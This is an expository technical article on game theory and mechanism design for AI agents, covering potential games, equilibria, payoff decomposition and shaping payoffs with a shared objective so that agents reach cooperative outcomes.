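# Shaping payoffs and designing mechanisms so that AI agents reach cooperative equilibria

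## Games, equilibria and what a designer can change

Payoff shaping changes what agents gain from their actions so that, by acting in their own interest, they reach an outcome that serves a common aim. It draws on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and on mechanism design, the economic study of how to write rules for auctions, markets and other dealings among self-interested parties. Both fields apply to AI because people and firms now delegate trading, bargaining and resource allocation to software agents, each of which works for whoever deployed it.

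Agents that each do their own job well can still produce a bad result together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% in a very short time, and automated high-frequency traders played a major part. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, cite that case and add a hypothetical one. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service's overall quality, q, is the lower of the two numbers, and people care only about q. Each agent also cares about q, but it gets a bonus of 4 for having the lower number, or 2 if the agents tie.

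When both agents choose 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 10, and the other then does best by dropping to 5. They keep undercutting each other until both choose 0 and get 2 each. The same thing happens on a scale of 1,000, where the bonus of 4 is tiny. So agents can produce a bad joint result even when each one's aims almost perfectly match human aims.

### Actions, utilities and equilibria

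A game consists of a set of agents (game theorists usually say players) and, for each agent, a set of actions and a utility function. Agent i acts to increase its utility $u_i$, a number that depends on every agent's actions. An action can be small, such as a single bid, or large. For example, Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat a firm's choice of which AI model to deploy, with which prompts and tools, as one action in a game between firms.

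The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two agents either cooperates or defects, with these utilities (the row agent's comes first):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to make their ideas accessible to an audience of psychologists.

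Defecting earns an agent 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it gains 1 whatever the other agent does. A dominant action is one that is best for an agent no matter what the others choose. Definitions differ slightly on ties. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, count one action as dominating another if it is never worse and is strictly better in at least one case. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is strictly better in every case, so it is strictly dominant.

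Many games have no dominant actions, and for those the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium: a choice of action for every agent from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. Write $a$ for the list of everyone's actions and $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent i. Then $a$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(a) \ge u_i(b_i, a_{-i})$$

for every agent i and every other action $b_i$ open to it. In the prisoner's dilemma only mutual defection passes this test. Both defectors would gladly switch to cooperation together, but the definition considers only one agent moving at a time, and an agent that switches alone falls from 1 to 0.

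Monderer and Tennenholtz regard the assumption that agents will be at an equilibrium as debatable, particularly when a game has several equilibria. They prefer the weaker assumption that no agent uses an action dominated by another of its actions.

Welfare, W, is the sum of all agents' utilities. It is 4 when both agents cooperate, 3 when only one defects and 2 when both do. Adding utilities makes sense only if they share a unit, such as money, and the sum ignores how the agents divide it. A designer, meaning whoever can change the agents' payoffs or the rules of the game, may also want to increase something other than welfare. Whatever the designer wants to increase is called the shared objective, Φ. In the service example, Φ is the quality q, which is neither agent's utility nor the sum of the two. *Incentive Design in a Distributed Problem with Strategic Agents* (2018) also recognizes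 that the aims of those who operate systems such as road networks and power grids can differ from the users' total utility.

The stag hunt is the other game needed here. In Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, a hunter who ought to stay at his post for the deer runs off after a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, observes that the story leaves open what a hare is worth next to a share of the deer, so the numbers are a matter of choice:

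| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, two hunters who both hunt stag get 4 each. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Neither action is dominant, since each hunter does best by matching the other. Both hunting stag (welfare 8) and both hunting hare (welfare 6) are therefore equilibria.

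Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, yet hunting hare is not foolish. A hunter who thinks the other will go for the stag with probability p expects 4p from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, so the stag is worth trying only if p is above 3/4. (If each hunter picks the stag with probability exactly 3/4, neither gains by changing, and this is a third equilibrium, in mixed or randomised actions. Expected welfare there is 6, no better than with two hare hunters.)

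### Two different problems

The prisoner's dilemma has no good equilibrium. Each agent gains by defecting, however well the agents reason and however much they trust each other's forecasts, so a designer who wants cooperation has to change the game. The stag hunt already has a good equilibrium, but it can be difficult to get the agents to reach it. Talk might be enough, because if a trusted outsider recommends the stag to both hunters and each expects the other to comply, it is in each hunter's interest to comply. The same recommendation wouldn't work in the prisoner's dilemma, because each agent would still gain by defecting.

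The price of anarchy is a standard measure of how much selfish choice can reduce a shared objective. It is the objective's value at the worst equilibrium divided by its highest attainable value, so a figure of 1 means that every equilibrium is as good as possible. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst.

| Game | Shared objective | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Highest value | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
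|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | welfare | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Stag hunt | welfare | 6 | 8 | 8 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Service example | quality q | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A price of stability below 1 means that no equilibrium attains the best value. If the price of stability differs from the price of anarchy, the value achieved depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. Both ratios need careful interpretation because they depend on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma raises its price of anarchy from 1/2 to 22/24 without changing anyone's incentives.

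Solving one problem often creates the other. Suppose that the two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and that each values a payoff one round later at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. If each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, cooperation is worth 2/(1 − γ) in total, while a defector gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium whenever γ is at least 1/2. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the agents now face a choice between a good equilibrium and a bad one, as in the stag hunt. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that in experiments on repeated games, standard learning algorithms tend to find the defecting equilibrium. They consider equilibrium selection understudied, and note that agents may not reach any equilibrium if each aims for the one it likes best.

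The service example behaves similarly if the designer removes the bonus, so that each agent's utility is q. The agents' interests then no longer conflict, but every tie is an equilibrium, including 0 and 0 as well as 7 and 7, because an agent that raises its quality alone does not improve the service. The bad equilibria are fragile, since choosing 7 is never worse for an agent and sometimes better.

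### What the designer controls

A designer has the most freedom when writing the rewards the agents train on. An engineer with a fleet of robots has this freedom because the robots have only the aims the engineer gives them. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) uses game theory in this setting to derive algorithms, not to describe selfish agents. The engineer assigns each agent a utility function, then picks a learning rule that brings the agents to an equilibrium.

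Suppose two robots can each watch one of two sites, worth 10 and 6, and a second robot at the same site adds nothing. If the engineer credits each robot with the full value of the site it watches, both go to the better site and the total value is 10. If robots at the same site split its value, each gets 5 at the better site, so one gains by moving to the other site for 6, and the total rises to 16. The utilities a designer assigns need not equal the designer's objective, and *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) says the method's value lies in the cases where they differ. The agents' utilities also need not add up to the objective, whereas shares of a real bill must add up to the amount owed.

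Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, study a general version of the robots' problem in which an agent may see only some of the others. They define the price of anarchy as the worst case over a class of games, because the designer may have to fix the utilities before knowing which sites exist or which of them each agent can reach. They then choose the utilities that make this worst case as good as possible. For covering problems like the one above, they cite earlier work with utilities that guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best total when every agent sees every other. The guarantees apply only to equilibria without randomisation, so they are uninformative for games that have no such equilibrium, which include some where agents see only part of the group.

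A designer has much less power over agents that others built, and may only be able to pay or fine them. Monderer and Tennenholtz's "interested party" is weaker still, because it can only promise payments that depend on what the agents do. It cannot rewrite the game, forbid actions or collect money. Its promises work only if it can observe the agents' actions and they believe it will pay.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating makes cooperation dominant. Cooperating then yields 3.5, compared with 3 for defecting, if the other agent cooperates, and 1.5, compared with 1, if it defects. A fine of 1.5 for defecting also makes cooperation dominant. Any bonus or fine above 1 would work, but the designer has to know the agents' utilities to calculate this threshold, and an operator often does not know them. The designer also needs a way to make or collect payments. Madmon and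 Tennenholtz think payments are plausible on commercial platforms that already charge for model calls or computing time, but point out that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority able to impose them.

Other designers can change only the rules. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a mechanism as a specification of the actions available to each agent and the outcome of each combination of actions. In classical mechanism design, a government or a seller typically writes these rules, which often include payments. A platform that cannot handle money can still remove an option, change the order of moves or recommend an action. Changing the order is enough to produce cooperation in the stag hunt. If one hunter moves first and the other sees the move, the second does best to join a stag hunt, so the first can choose stag and expect the second to follow.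 In the prisoner's dilemma, the second mover defects whatever the first does, so changing the order does not help and the platform would have to forbid defection.

Banning a tool can raise total welfare and still leave one party worse off, as an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz shows. Two firms send AI agents to bargain over a contract. Each firm chooses between a costly model and a cheap one, and firm 2 may add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both firms choose cheap models and firm 2 adds the tool. Welfare, the sum of the firms' utilities, is then 7.80, although both firms would do better with costly models and no tool, where welfare is 8.14. If the platform forbids the tool, the firms still choose cheap models, and welfare rises to 8.47. Firm 1's utility rises from 3.90 to 4.62, but firm 2's falls from 3.90 to 3.85,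 which gives firm 2 a reason to look for a way around the ban.

A ban can also backfire by creating a worse equilibrium. The same two researchers used data on bargaining between language models to compute the equilibria of a game in which each side chooses one of 13 models. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised welfare at equilibrium by about 11%. When the researchers allowed Gemini 1.5 Flash too, the game had another equilibrium, with lower welfare than under no restriction. These models are now old, but any designer who removes options still has to check every equilibrium of the remaining game.

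Mathematically, a ban is a fine too large for anyone to pay, so a designer who can impose fines can also forbid actions, provided that the designer can detect those actions and collect the fines. One party can also hold several of these powers. For example, a company that trains its own agents and runs the marketplace where they meet can edit their rewards, charge them fees and restrict their tools.

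When agents come from many makers, control over their training is the least realistic assumption. *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, asks for approaches that work on "self-interested" agents. The Foundation does not expect to fund work in which agents share rewards, or work that needs control over how every agent is designed or trained. It reasons that advanced agents with conflicting goals will meet in the real world, and that good outcomes should not depend on their makers having agreed beforehand. It also encourages applicants to name the kind of institution that would act as the mechanism designer, which is reasonable because a payment scheme cannot change agents' payoffs unless someone runs it. Methods that rewrite training rewards remain useful within a single organisation's fleet.

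### Two meanings of "potential"

The word "potential" has two meanings in work on changing payoffs. A game potential, P, is a single function of all agents' actions. When only one agent changes its action, P changes by the same amount as that agent's payoff. A state potential, ψ, is a number that a designer assigns to each state of an environment that unfolds over time, such as each position on a board, and uses to build extra training rewards. A designer can define a state potential for any such environment, but many games have no game potential.

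## What a potential function is and when a game has one

The number of defectors is a potential function for the prisoner's dilemma. An agent always gains 1 by switching to defection and loses 1 by switching back, and the count changes by the same amount. Robert Rosenthal used a function of this kind in 1973 to prove that every game in a family modelled on traffic has an equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in 1996.

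### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

A function P of all agents' actions is an exact potential if

$$u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = P(b_i, a_{-i}) - P(a_i, a_{-i})$$

for every agent i, every pair of its actions $a_i$ and $b_i$, and every choice $a_{-i}$ by the others. An exact potential game is a game that has such a function. The condition concerns only differences, so adding a constant to P gives another potential for the same game.

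The stag hunt also has an exact potential. If P is 0 when one hunter hunts stag and the other hunts hare, it must be 1 when both hunt stag, because the hare hunter gains 1 by switching to stag. It must be 3 when both hunt hare, because the lone stag hunter gains 3 by switching to hare.

Whether a potential is exact depends on the units of each agent's utility. If one hunter's payoffs double, neither hunter's choices change, but that hunter's gains are now twice the changes in P. A weighted potential allows for this because it only requires agent i's gain to equal $w_i$ times the change in P, where $w_i$ is a positive constant for each agent. The original P is a weighted potential for the new stag hunt, with weight 2 for the hunter whose payoffs doubled and 1 for the other.

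An ordinal potential only has to match the sign of each gain. Suppose that in a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, the row agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator but 2 by defecting against a defector, while the column agent always gains 1 by defecting. This game has no weighted potential, because no choice of weights can fit both the row agent's two different gains and the column agent's constant one. But the number of defectors rises whenever an agent gains by switching, so it is an ordinal potential. Every exact potential is also a weighted potential with all weights equal to 1, and every weighted potential is also ordinal.

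The counterpart for sequential games is the Markov potential game, in which a single function tracks how each agent's long-run value changes when only that agent changes its policy.

### Why a potential guarantees an equilibrium

Suppose the outcome $a^*$ maximises P. If an agent could gain by changing only its own action, that change would raise P above its maximum, which is impossible. So $a^*$ is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which no agent randomises. A finite game has finitely many outcomes, so P must have a maximum. Every finite game with a potential therefore has a pure Nash equilibrium.

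Agents can also reach an equilibrium without knowing P if, from any starting outcome, they switch one at a time to actions that raise their own payoffs. Each switch raises P, so the agents never return to an earlier outcome. The game has finitely many outcomes, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium because anywhere else some agent could still gain by switching. Both arguments use only the sign of the change in P, so they also hold for ordinal potentials.

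The agents may take a long time to stop. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion possible outcomes, and the argument alone doesn't rule out passing through a great many of them. The agents also may not reach the highest value of P, because they stop at any outcome where no agent can raise P by changing its action alone. In the stag hunt, both agents hunting hare is an equilibrium and so is both hunting stag, though P is 3 when they hunt hare and 1 when they hunt stag.

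The agents must also take turns. Suppose the two robots, which split the value of any site they share, both start at the better site. Each would gain by moving to the other site alone. If both move at once, they get 3 each there, and each would then get 10 by going back alone. If the robots always react to the last position at the same moment, they go back and forth forever, even though the game has an exact potential.

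### Testing whether a game has a potential

One test compares each agent's utility with P. A game has the exact potential P if and only if

$$u_i(a) = P(a) + h_i(a_{-i})$$

for every agent, where $h_i$ depends only on what the others do. The proof is short: the gains in $u_i$ and P agree for every change of agent i's action exactly when the difference $u_i - P$ does not vary with that action. The term $h_i$ is nonstrategic, because agent i cannot affect it. In the prisoner's dilemma, where P counts defectors, $h_i$ is 2 if the other agent cooperates and −1 if it defects.

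That test needs a candidate for P, but another uses only the utilities. It involves two agents, i and j, who each switch between two actions while everyone else's action stays fixed. Agent i switches, then j switches, then i switches back, then j switches back. The game is now where it started, so the changes in P add up to zero, and in an exact potential game the movers' gains must too. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) also lists the converse, that a game has an exact potential if the gains around every such cycle add up to zero.

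To see why, we can set P to 0 at some starting outcome and define P elsewhere as the sum of the moving agents' gains along a path from the start. This definition works only if every path to an outcome gives the same sum. Swapping two consecutive moves by different agents changes the sum by the total around one four-step cycle, which is zero. Repeated swaps turn any path into one where agent 1 makes all its moves first, then agent 2, and so on. Each agent's gains then add up to the gain from a single direct switch, so the sum depends only on where the path starts and ends.

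Matching pennies fails the test. Each of two agents shows heads or tails. The row agent wins 1 from the column agent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In matching pennies, when both agents show heads, the column agent gains 2 by switching to tails. The row agent then gains 2 by switching to tails, the column agent gains 2 by returning to heads, and the row agent gains 2 by returning to heads. The gains around this cycle sum to 8 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential. It has no ordinal potential either, because P would have to rise four times in a row and end where it began. At every outcome one agent gains by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium.

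A potential is sufficient for a pure equilibrium but not necessary. The service example, in which two agents undercut each other's quality for a bonus, has a pure equilibrium at 0 and 0 but no potential. If agent 1 starts at quality 7 and agent 2 at 6, agent 1 gains 3 by dropping to 5, agent 2 then gains 3 by dropping to 4, agent 1 gains nothing by returning to 7, and agent 2 gains 2 by returning to 6. An ordinal potential would have to rise three times, stay level once and end at its starting value, which is impossible.

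When two agents have h actions each, checking $(h-1)^2$ cycles is enough. Each of these cycles combines each agent's fixed reference action with one of that agent's other actions. Madmon and Tennenholtz analysed a two-sided choice among 13 language models, which would need 144 checks.

For agents whose actions are numbers on an interval and whose utilities are smooth, the cycle test becomes a condition on derivatives. An exact potential exists if and only if, for every pair of agents,

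$$\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial a_i\, \partial a_j} = \frac{\partial^2 u_j}{\partial a_i\, \partial a_j}.$$

The left side measures how much a small increase in agent j's action changes what agent i gains from increasing its own. The right side measures the same thing with i and j swapped.

### Congestion games

In a congestion game, agents choose among shared resources such as roads, communication links or the robots' sites. Each agent picks a set of resources, and each resource r pays every one of its users an amount $c_r(k)$ that depends only on the number of users, k. The amount is negative if using the resource is a cost, as it is for a driver in traffic. Rosenthal's potential is

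$$P(a) = \sum_r \sum_{k=1}^{n_r(a)} c_r(k),$$

where $n_r(a)$ is the number of agents using resource r. To compute it, imagine that the users of a resource arrive one after another, and add up what each one gets on arrival. An agent that leaves a resource with n users removes the last term, $c_r(n)$, which is what it was receiving. An agent that joins a resource with n users adds the term $c_r(n+1)$, which is what it now receives. Every gain therefore equals the change in P.

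The two robots play a congestion game under both of the reward rules described earlier, but the two rules produce different potentials:

| | Both at the site worth 10 | One at each site | Both at the site worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value watched | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| P if robots split the value | 15 | 16 | 9 |
| P if each gets full credit | 20 | 16 | 12 |

Splitting the value makes P highest at the best outcome, whereas full credit makes it highest when both robots watch the same site. The engineer's choice of rewards in this game therefore determines which function the robots increase.

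Monderer and Shapley proved the converse of Rosenthal's result by showing that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game. The resources need not correspond to anything real. For example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a congestion game if each agent has a road that it always uses, worth 2 to a lone user and nothing when shared. A defector also uses the other agent's road, which earns it nothing, and collects a private prize of 1. A lone defector therefore gets 2 + 1 = 3 and the cooperator gets 0, as in the original table.

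The translation also shows that P omits the harm a defector does to the other agent. The defector crowds the other agent's road and lowers its payoff by 2, but P excludes this loss to an existing user because Rosenthal's sum includes only the payoff each newcomer receives.

### A potential need not measure anything good

In the prisoner's dilemma, P and welfare move in opposite directions:

| Outcome | P | Welfare W |
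|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 4 |
| Row agent alone defects | 1 | 3 |
| Column agent alone defects | 1 | 3 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 |

Here W = 4 − P, so whenever an agent changes its action to raise its own payoff, welfare falls by 1, and the outcome with the highest potential has the lowest welfare. The stag hunt has a milder form of this problem. Its potential is highest when both agents hunt hare, but welfare is higher when both hunt stag.

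Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Battling Influencers Game*, analyse a richer case. Several influencers each choose a position $x_i$ from a bounded set, and a receiver who does not act strategically ends up at a weighted sum $\hat{x}$ of those positions. Influencer $i$'s loss is the squared distance between $\hat{x}$ and its target $t_i$ for the receiver. The influencers could be political parties, advertisers, or people who supply data for training an AI system to follow human values. In the last case, the receiver is the training algorithm.

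When positions are points on a line, the derivative test shows that the game has a potential function, because influencer i's loss and influencer j's loss have the same cross-derivative, $2w_iw_j$, where the w's are the weights on the two influencers' positions. Because the influencers minimise losses, they lower the potential function φ, and P is −φ. Wu and colleagues show that φ is convex (bowl-shaped), so the pure equilibria are exactly its minima, and no influencer can get stuck at a merely local optimum, as two stag hunters can.

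At those minima, if the targets are all different, at most one influencer chooses a position that is not on the edge of the permitted set. The others exaggerate as far as the rules allow. An influencer away from the edge could move in either direction, so it stays put only if the receiver is exactly at its target, and the receiver cannot be at two targets at once.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two influencers who choose numbers from 0 to 6 and a receiver who takes the average. If one influencer's target is below 3 and the other's is above it, they play 0 and 6, and the receiver ends up at 3. If both targets are below 3, the receiver ends up at the one nearer to 3. With targets of 1 and 2, for example, the influencers play 0 and 4 in equilibrium, and the receiver ends up at 2. The second influencer presents itself as being above 3 even though its target is below 3.

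The equilibrium fails badly if the shared objective is truthful reporting, but if the objective is the influencers' own welfare, the harm varies with their targets. With targets of 2 and 4, truthful positions and extreme ones both bring the receiver to 3, so the exaggeration does not reduce the influencers' welfare. With targets of 1 and 2, moving from truthful positions to the equilibrium raises the total loss from 0.5 to 1 and P from 2.75 to 4.

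The influencers can find this equilibrium without knowing each other's targets. If they take turns and each plays its best response to the others' latest positions, they descend φ together. Self-interested steps lead reliably to an equilibrium in a potential game, which makes such games attractive to a designer but also makes a bad equilibrium easy to reach.

### Splitting a game into three parts

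Most games have no exact potential, but every finite game has a part that does. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) proves that any finite game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a potential part, a harmonic part and a nonstrategic part.

The nonstrategic part of agent i's utility is its average over i's own actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, this average is 2.5 for an agent facing a cooperator and 0.5 for one facing a defector. Subtracting these averages leaves −0.5 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, whatever the other agent does. If two games differ only in their nonstrategic parts, an agent gains the same amount from changing its own action in either game, so the games have the same equilibria. Candogan and colleagues call such games strategically equivalent.

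The rest of the procedure treats the game as a network. Each outcome is a node, and a link joins any two outcomes that differ in only one agent's action. Each link carries a flow equal to that agent's gain from the switch. A standard theorem about network flows splits this flow into two parts. One part runs consistently uphill, so it gives every node a height, which is the potential. The other part, called harmonic, circulates, with as much flowing into each node as out of it. Matching pennies, which has a flow of 2 around its four-step cycle, and ordinary rock-paper-scissors are both purely harmonic.

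For two agents with h actions each, Candogan and colleagues give explicit formulas. Let A and B be the payoff tables of the row and column agents after removal of the nonstrategic part, and write S for (A + B)/2 and D for (A − B)/2. Then

$$\text{potential part} = (S + \Gamma,\; S - \Gamma), \qquad \text{harmonic part} = (D - \Gamma,\; -D + \Gamma),$$

where $\Gamma = \frac{1}{2h}(A\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^TB)$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The correction Γ keeps nonstrategic terms out of both parts. Apart from that correction, the potential part is what the agents' interests have in common, and the harmonic part is a game in which one agent's gain is the other's loss.

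If a game has no harmonic part, it is an exact potential game and has the same equilibria as a team game in which every agent receives P. A game with no potential part almost never has a pure equilibrium, but it is always an equilibrium for every agent to choose uniformly at random among its actions.

The nonstrategic part of a game does not affect which outcomes are equilibria, so a designer cannot change behaviour by paying an agent based only on what the others do. It does strongly affect how good the equilibria are. Without it, the prisoner's dilemma pays each player 0.5 for mutual defection and −0.5 for mutual cooperation, so it is no longer a dilemma. Candogan and colleagues prove that changing only the nonstrategic part can turn any game into one whose pure equilibria are exactly its Pareto optimal outcomes, those where no agent can do better without another doing worse. An observer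 who sees only choices cannot detect the nonstrategic part, which makes it harder to infer utilities from behaviour.

The split is unique for any given game, but it can change when the game is altered in ways that make no strategic difference, as Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decomposition of Games*. If the row agent's payoffs in matching pennies double, to 2 and −2, the equilibrium stays the same, but S now has entries of 1/2 and −1/2, so the game has acquired a potential part. Giving the row agent a second, identical way to show tails also changes the split, though it adds no meaningful option. To make the splits match across such changes, Abdou and colleagues have to attach weights to the actions and payoffs and adjust those weights along with the game. The size of a game's potential part therefore depends on the units of each utility and on how the analyst lists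 the actions.

### Games that are close to potential games

A game with a small harmonic part has some of the useful properties of potential games. Candogan and colleagues prove that if two games have the same agents and actions and their utilities never differ by more than ε, then at any equilibrium of one game, no agent could gain more than 2ε in the other by changing its action alone. Suppose a designer approximates a game by a potential game whose utilities differ from the original's by at most 0.1. If the designer chooses the actions that maximise the potential P, no agent in the original game can gain more than 0.2 by changing its action alone.

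The bound limits how much an agent can gain by deviating, but it does not guarantee that a true equilibrium is nearby. For example, the utilities in matching pennies with stakes of 0.05 are within 0.05 of those in a game that always pays zero, which is a potential game where every outcome is an equilibrium. No agent can gain more than 0.1 by deviating from any outcome of the small-stakes game, but that game has no pure equilibrium, so the agents have a reason to keep switching.

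Whether agents' behaviour converges in such games depends on how they learn. Later work by Candogan and two colleagues shows that it still converges in slight perturbations of potential games when agents take turns responding to what the others are doing. In bidding and pricing software, agents often all adjust at once instead. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on such agents across the whole range from harmonic to potential games.

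They measure how close a game is to a potential game with a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{potentialness} = \frac{\lVert \text{potential flow}\rVert}{\lVert \text{potential flow}\rVert + \lVert \text{harmonic flow}\rVert},$$

where the bars denote the ordinary length of a vector, here the list of flows on all links. Exact potential games score 1 and harmonic games score 0.

The agents in the experiments use online mirror descent, a no-regret method. In the long run, a no-regret learner's average payoff is at least what its best fixed action in hindsight would have earned. Each agent keeps a probability for every action. After each round, it multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Bichler and colleagues count a run as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, every agent's payoff is within one part in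 100 million of what its best response would earn.

Some standard games show the pattern:

| Game | Potentialness | Does learning reach a pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | No |
| Jordan game (a variable form of matching pennies) | 0 to 0.5 | No |
| Shapley game (three actions each) | 0.36 | No |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.94 | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | Yes |

In the battle of the sexes, two agents want to meet but prefer different places. Whether the game has an exact potential depends on its payoffs. The version that Candogan and colleagues use, with payoffs of 3 and 2 for meeting and 0 for missing each other, passes the cycle test and so has one.

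For the main experiment, Bichler and colleagues generated a million games for each combination of numbers of agents and actions, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. They looked for strict pure equilibria, in which any agent that switched actions alone would get a lower payoff, because this type of learning can reliably settle only on these outcomes. Games with higher potentialness were more likely to have such an equilibrium. Among the games that had one, learning was more likely to reach an equilibrium when potentialness was higher. Learning rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 but mostly did in games above 0.6. The result held whether agents started with equal or random probabilities for their actions.

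Average potentialness fell as the researchers added agents or actions, and the scores clustered more tightly. Both changes result from the number of dimensions in each part of the game. A game in which two agents have two actions each has eight payoff dimensions, of which four are nonstrategic, three are potential and one is harmonic. With ten agents and many actions, the harmonic part has about nine times as many dimensions as the potential part. Random payoffs spread evenly over the dimensions, so potentialness is typically near 1/4 for ten agents with many actions and near 1/2 for two agents with many actions. A large game with no particular structure is therefore a poor candidate for this kind of learning, even though about 63% of large random games have a pure equilibrium.

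Economic games have structure, and learning converged in most of the ones Bichler and colleagues tried. They tested first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder pays its own bid; second-price auctions, in which it pays the second-highest bid; and Tullock contests, in which an agent's chance of winning is proportional to its bid. The exception was the all-pay auction, in which losers pay their bids too. It had the lowest potentialness, and it has no pure equilibrium when the bidders know each other's valuations. When valuations were private and could take two or four values, potentialness rose, the auction gained a pure equilibrium and learning converged to it. That test covered only two bidders with four possible bids each.

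First-price and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts. Switching between their payment rules changes only the potential and nonstrategic parts, so the cyclic conflict comes from the rule that gives everything to the highest bidder. Contests soften that rule and score higher. A designer who wants bidding software to converge may therefore do better by changing how the auction allocates the prize than by changing what bidders pay.

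Potentialness predicts the average rate at which learning converges across many games better than the rate in a single game. Random games with similar scores had widely different rates, and the experiments used only one learning method. The measure also has the same dependence on payoff units that Abdou and colleagues describe. Multiplying the row agent's payoffs in matching pennies by 5 raises the score from 0 to 0.4, though the game still has no pure equilibrium.

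Computing the score requires the full payoff table and a matrix that grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, the matrix has about ten thousand entries for two agents and tens of millions for four. The largest games in the study had three agents with 12 actions each or four agents with 7 each. For bigger systems, a designer has to derive a potential from the game's structure, as Rosenthal did for congestion games, or design the payoffs so that the game has one.

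## Adding a shared objective to the agents' payoffs

A designer can give every agent a stake in the shared objective by changing agent i's payoff from $u_i(a)$ to

$$u_i(a) + \alpha\,\Phi(a).$$

The shaping weight α ≥ 0 sets how strongly Φ counts. At α = 0, the game is unchanged. When α is very large, the agents act almost like a team that cares only about Φ. The designer must be able to measure Φ to add this term.

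When Φ is welfare, several other schemes give agents the same incentives. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, model partly altruistic agents, who put weight 1 − λ on their own payoff and λ on the group's. Dividing by 1 − λ doesn't change an agent's choices, and it gives $u_i + \alpha W$ with α = λ/(1 − λ). Agents can also share their rewards, without any outside money. If each of two agents keeps a fraction s of its reward and gives the rest to the other, its payoff is $(2s-1)u_i + (1-s)W$, which is equivalent to α = (1 − s)/(2s − 1) when s is above 1/2.

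### Games that already have a potential

If the original game has an exact potential P, the shaped game has the exact potential P + αΦ. When agent i changes its action, $u_i$ changes by as much as P does, so its shaped payoff, $u_i$ + αΦ, changes by as much as P + αΦ. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison et al., 2019) states the corresponding result for Markov potential games, in which agents act over many time steps. In these games, the agents must also discount the future at the same rate, because otherwise they would value the same stream of added rewards differently.

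If a game has only a weighted potential, adding a shared objective can leave it with no pure equilibrium. Suppose two agents both want their coins to match. The row agent gets 3 for a match and −3 for a mismatch, while the column agent gets 1 and −1. The designer wants a mismatch, so Φ is 2 when the coins differ and −2 when they match. With α = 1, the row agent now gets 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, while the column agent gets −1 and 1. The original game had two pure equilibria that were good for both agents, but the new game is matching pennies, which has none. Pure equilibria also disappear for every other α between 1/2 and 3/2. Giving the row agent three times the column agent's shaping term avoids the problem, because the agents' gains then stay in the ratio 3 to 1.

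With an exact potential, raising α never lowers Φ at the outcome that maximises the shaped potential. The proof, derived here, needs two inequalities. Let $a$ maximise P + αΦ, and let $b$ maximise P + α′Φ for some larger weight α′. Then

$$P(a) + \alpha\Phi(a) \ge P(b) + \alpha\Phi(b),$$
$$P(b) + \alpha'\Phi(b) \ge P(a) + \alpha'\Phi(a).$$

Adding them cancels P and leaves

$$(\alpha' - \alpha)\,(\Phi(b) - \Phi(a)) \ge 0.$$

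Since α′ is larger than α, Φ(b) is at least Φ(a). If several outcomes tie for the maximum, the argument works for any of them.

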